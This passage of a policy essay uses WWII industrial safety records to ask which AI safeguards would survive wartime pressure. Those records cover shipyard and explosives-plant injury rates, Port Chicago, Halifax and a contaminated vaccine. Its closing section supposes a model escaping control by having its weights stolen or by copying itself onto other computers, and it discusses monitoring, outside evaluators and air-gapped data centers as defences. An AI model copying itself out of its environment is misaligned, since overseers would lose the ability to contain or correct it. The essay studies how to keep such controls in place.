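American shipyards became more dangerous as they filled with inexperienced workers. In 1941, the 93 yards covered by the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Shipyard Injuries and Their Causes, 1941* (1943) had 27 disabling injuries per million hours worked. The shipyard injury rate rose to 33.1 in 1942. Early in 1943 the Navy and the Maritime Commission, which ordered merchant ships, approved a safety code for the private yards that built for them. The U.S. Maritime Commission's *Minimum Requirements for Safety and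 Industrial Health in Contract Shipyards* gave instructions for particular jobs, such as providing workers who breathed lead fumes every day with an exhaust hood or a respirator, and regular medical tests.

The injury rate fell to 31.5 in 1943 and 23.6 in 1944. Kossoris (1945), in *Work Injuries in the United States During 1944*, attributed the fall largely to the Maritime Commission's accident prevention program. The program probably deserves only part of the credit, because by 1944 workers also had more experience and many yards were building the same type of ship repeatedly. McElroy and McCormack (1945), in *Fatal Work Injuries in Shipyards, 1943 and 1944*, estimated that accidents still killed about 700 workers in those two years and disabled another 173,000, most of them temporarily. Falls caused 39% of the deaths for which they had details.

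Munitions plants had also become safer since the First World War, at least from poisoning. A commonly repeated count gives 475 American deaths from TNT poisoning in less than eight months of the first war, while doctors recorded 22 in all of the second. There are no comparable accident rates for the first war's plants. For the second, *Work Injuries in the United States During 1943* (Kossoris, 1944) reports 5.3 disabling injuries per million hours in the explosives industry, compared with 20.0 in all manufacturing.

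Injuries were much less frequent in explosives plants than in manufacturing as a whole, but they were more often severe. Death or permanent total disability made up 4.6% of injuries in explosives plants and 0.4% in all manufacturing. An hour's work in an explosives plant was therefore about three times as likely to kill or totally and permanently disable someone. A plant could also go years without a serious accident and then have one that killed dozens of people. In June 1942 an explosion at an ordnance plant in Elwood, Illinois, killed 48.

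| Injury rates | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing, all injuries (1926 = 100) | 75.3 | 85.8 | 93.5 | 94.4 | 88.3 |
| Manufacturing, deaths and permanent total disabilities (1926 = 100) | 71.4 | 80.3 | 70.7 | 70.7 | 62.8 |
| Manufacturing, injuries per million hours | – | – | 19.9 | 20.0 | 18.4 |
| Private shipyards, injuries per million hours | – | 27 | 33.1 | 31.5 | 23.6 |

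Manufacturing injuries became about 25% more frequent between 1940 and 1943, but the worst injuries did not. Factories may have kept the rules against deadly hazards while neglecting smaller ones. Better medical care could also explain part of the difference, by saving people who would once have died.

The rates per million hours are hard to compare across years because they cover different plants each year. In meatpacking, for example, the rate fell from 47.6 in 1943 to 35.9 in 1944, but it hardly changed at the 202 plants that reported in both years. The indexes avoid this problem by following the same plants from one year to the next, but they miss a new plant's first year, when its workers have the least experience. The figures also leave out navy yards and people in uniform, including the loaders at Port Chicago.

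### Why some rules held

Commanders have a practical reason to keep a safety rule if accidents slow production. Kossoris estimated that American industry lost 43.6 million working days to injuries in 1944, as much as 145,000 people work in a year. A shipyard that put up guardrails kept more of its welders at work. But the disasters also hurt the war effort. The Halifax explosion wrecked part of a vital port, Port Chicago lost its pier, and hepatitis put tens of thousands of soldiers in hospital just as the United States was going to war. The rules against these disasters still gave way, so commanders did not always protect what mattered most to the war.

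The explanation works better for losses that supervisors see every week, such as workers falling off scaffolds. Goss could see tonnage figures every day but had never seen a ship explode at his pier. The warning signs he did have were improving, since Port Chicago had been sending back fewer damaged munitions in the months before the disaster.

Explosives plants are an exception even to this version, because they kept strict rules against an event that most of their managers would never see. Their owners had long experience of explosions, and before the war they had adopted the American Table of Distances, which sets how far explosives must be from other buildings. Spacing is harder for a hurried manager to abandon than safety lectures, because it is built into the site. Distance also limited civilian deaths at Port Chicago. The Navy had put the pier in a sparsely populated area, and although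 the ship and pier held about 1,900 tons of high explosives, only three of the dead were civilians with no connection to the Navy or the ships.

An inspector from outside the production command might also keep a rule in force. Port Chicago is the best evidence for this, because the officer who set the loading target could also turn inspectors away. But the Maritime Commission needed ships as badly as anyone, and its safety program still seems to have worked. It was outside the individual yards, which may have been enough. The vaccine also counts against this explanation, since the Rockefeller Foundation was outside the Army and still made the mistake. No test for the virus existed, so an inspector could not have found it and could only have banned serum altogether.

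Inspectors also need to understand the work. The Port Chicago court said that a Coast Guard team that had worked there earlier had not made loading safer, partly because it applied methods meant for commercial piers. The Navy had an interest in saying this, but the complaint is plausible.

The people in danger can sometimes defend a rule themselves. Shipyard workers could complain through their unions or look for another job, although wartime labor controls made leaving harder. The government encouraged unions to take part in safety work, and the War Production Board's booklet *Industrial Health and Safety* gave them suggestions. Soldiers could not refuse the vaccine, and the Navy prosecuted loaders who refused to work. Most people in Halifax did not know what the burning *Mont-Blanc* was carrying, but its crew did, and nearly all of them survived.

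But the freedom to leave did not make every job safe. Civilian dockworkers could quit, yet in 1943 they had 91.3 disabling injuries per million hours worked, one of the highest rates in American industry. The Navy improved its loading rules after the Port Chicago explosion while it was punishing the men who had protested, so the size of the disaster seems to have mattered more than the loaders' power to complain.

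### What came back after the fighting

The relaxed rules were restored fastest after a disaster that everyone could see. Before the war ended, the Army had removed serum from its vaccine, within weeks of recognizing the outbreak, and the Navy had made most of its changes at ammunition piers, in about a year. Halifax's later precautions were tested in July 1945, when an ammunition barge blew up at a naval depot on Bedford Basin. Fires and explosions continued into the next day, but officials evacuated much of the north of the city and only one person died, according to the Nova Scotia Archives' *Explosion of Munitions at Magazine near Dartmouth*.

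Ordinary factory safety took longer to recover. *Work Injuries in the United States During 1950* (McElroy and Barker, 1952) reports that the manufacturing injury rate fell from 20.0 in 1943 to 14.5 in 1949, although changes in method account for some of the fall. The rate rose again in 1950 and by December was 14% higher than a year earlier. The Korean War began in June, but the rate was already above its year-earlier level in May, so rearmament cannot be the only cause.

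British unions gave up many workplace practices during the First World War in return for a government pledge to restore them, and in 1919 Parliament legally required employers to do so. Those practices mostly protected jobs rather than safety. The unions were still strong enough after the war to demand that the pledge be kept.

The shipyard code, by contrast, was strict but depended on wartime contracts. The federal government did not issue binding safety rules for shipyards until 1960. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which Congress created in 1970, adopted its own shipyard standards in 1972, according to ISHN's *DOL issues final rule to protect shipyard workers*. By then, many wartime shipyard workers were dying of diseases caused by asbestos.

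The 1943 code called for ventilation or respirators and for medical examinations in asbestos work, but many yards let insulation workers breathe thick dust without protection. In 1946 Walter Fleischer, Philip Drinker and colleagues examined 1,074 workers who covered pipes on naval ships, found only three cases of asbestosis, and concluded that the job was not dangerous. But about 95% of the workers had done the job for less than ten years, which was too short for most cases to appear.

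### What this means for AI safeguards

Armies at war would probably keep the AI safeguards that prevent failures their own troops can see, such as attacks on friendly vehicles. War could make these safeguards stricter, as it did with safety rules in the shipyards.

Safeguards against a rare loss of control are more like the rules at Port Chicago. Monitoring a model uses computing power every day, but a commander might never see the accident it prevents. A fall in minor incidents would also be little evidence of safety, since Port Chicago's record of damaged munitions was improving before the explosion.

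Delayed harm is even easier to miss. If the Pentagon took the model in the earlier example ten weeks early and nothing went wrong in that time, officials would still know little about whether it was safe. The first soldiers who received the contaminated yellow fever vaccine took about fourteen weeks to fall ill. The Army could then switch to another vaccine, but switching to another model would not recover stolen weights or remove copies that a model had already made of itself on other computers.

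The Navy's experience suggests that the official waiting for a model should not be able to dismiss its outside evaluators. The evaluators would also have to understand military networks, or commanders would have a reasonable excuse to ignore them. Even then, they might fail to detect a flaw in the model, and would have to argue for a general precaution without proof that the model was dangerous.

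The explosives industry is the most useful precedent for rules meant to prevent a rare catastrophe. Its rules held partly because companies had built them into their plants before the war. An AI developer could likewise house its most dangerous models in a data center with no internet connection and use hardware that makes the weights hard to copy. A government could still order the company to undo these measures, but that would take time, during which engineers could object. Distance protected the towns around an explosives plant even when a building blew up, whereas an isolated data center would protect outsiders only while the model and its weights stayed inside.
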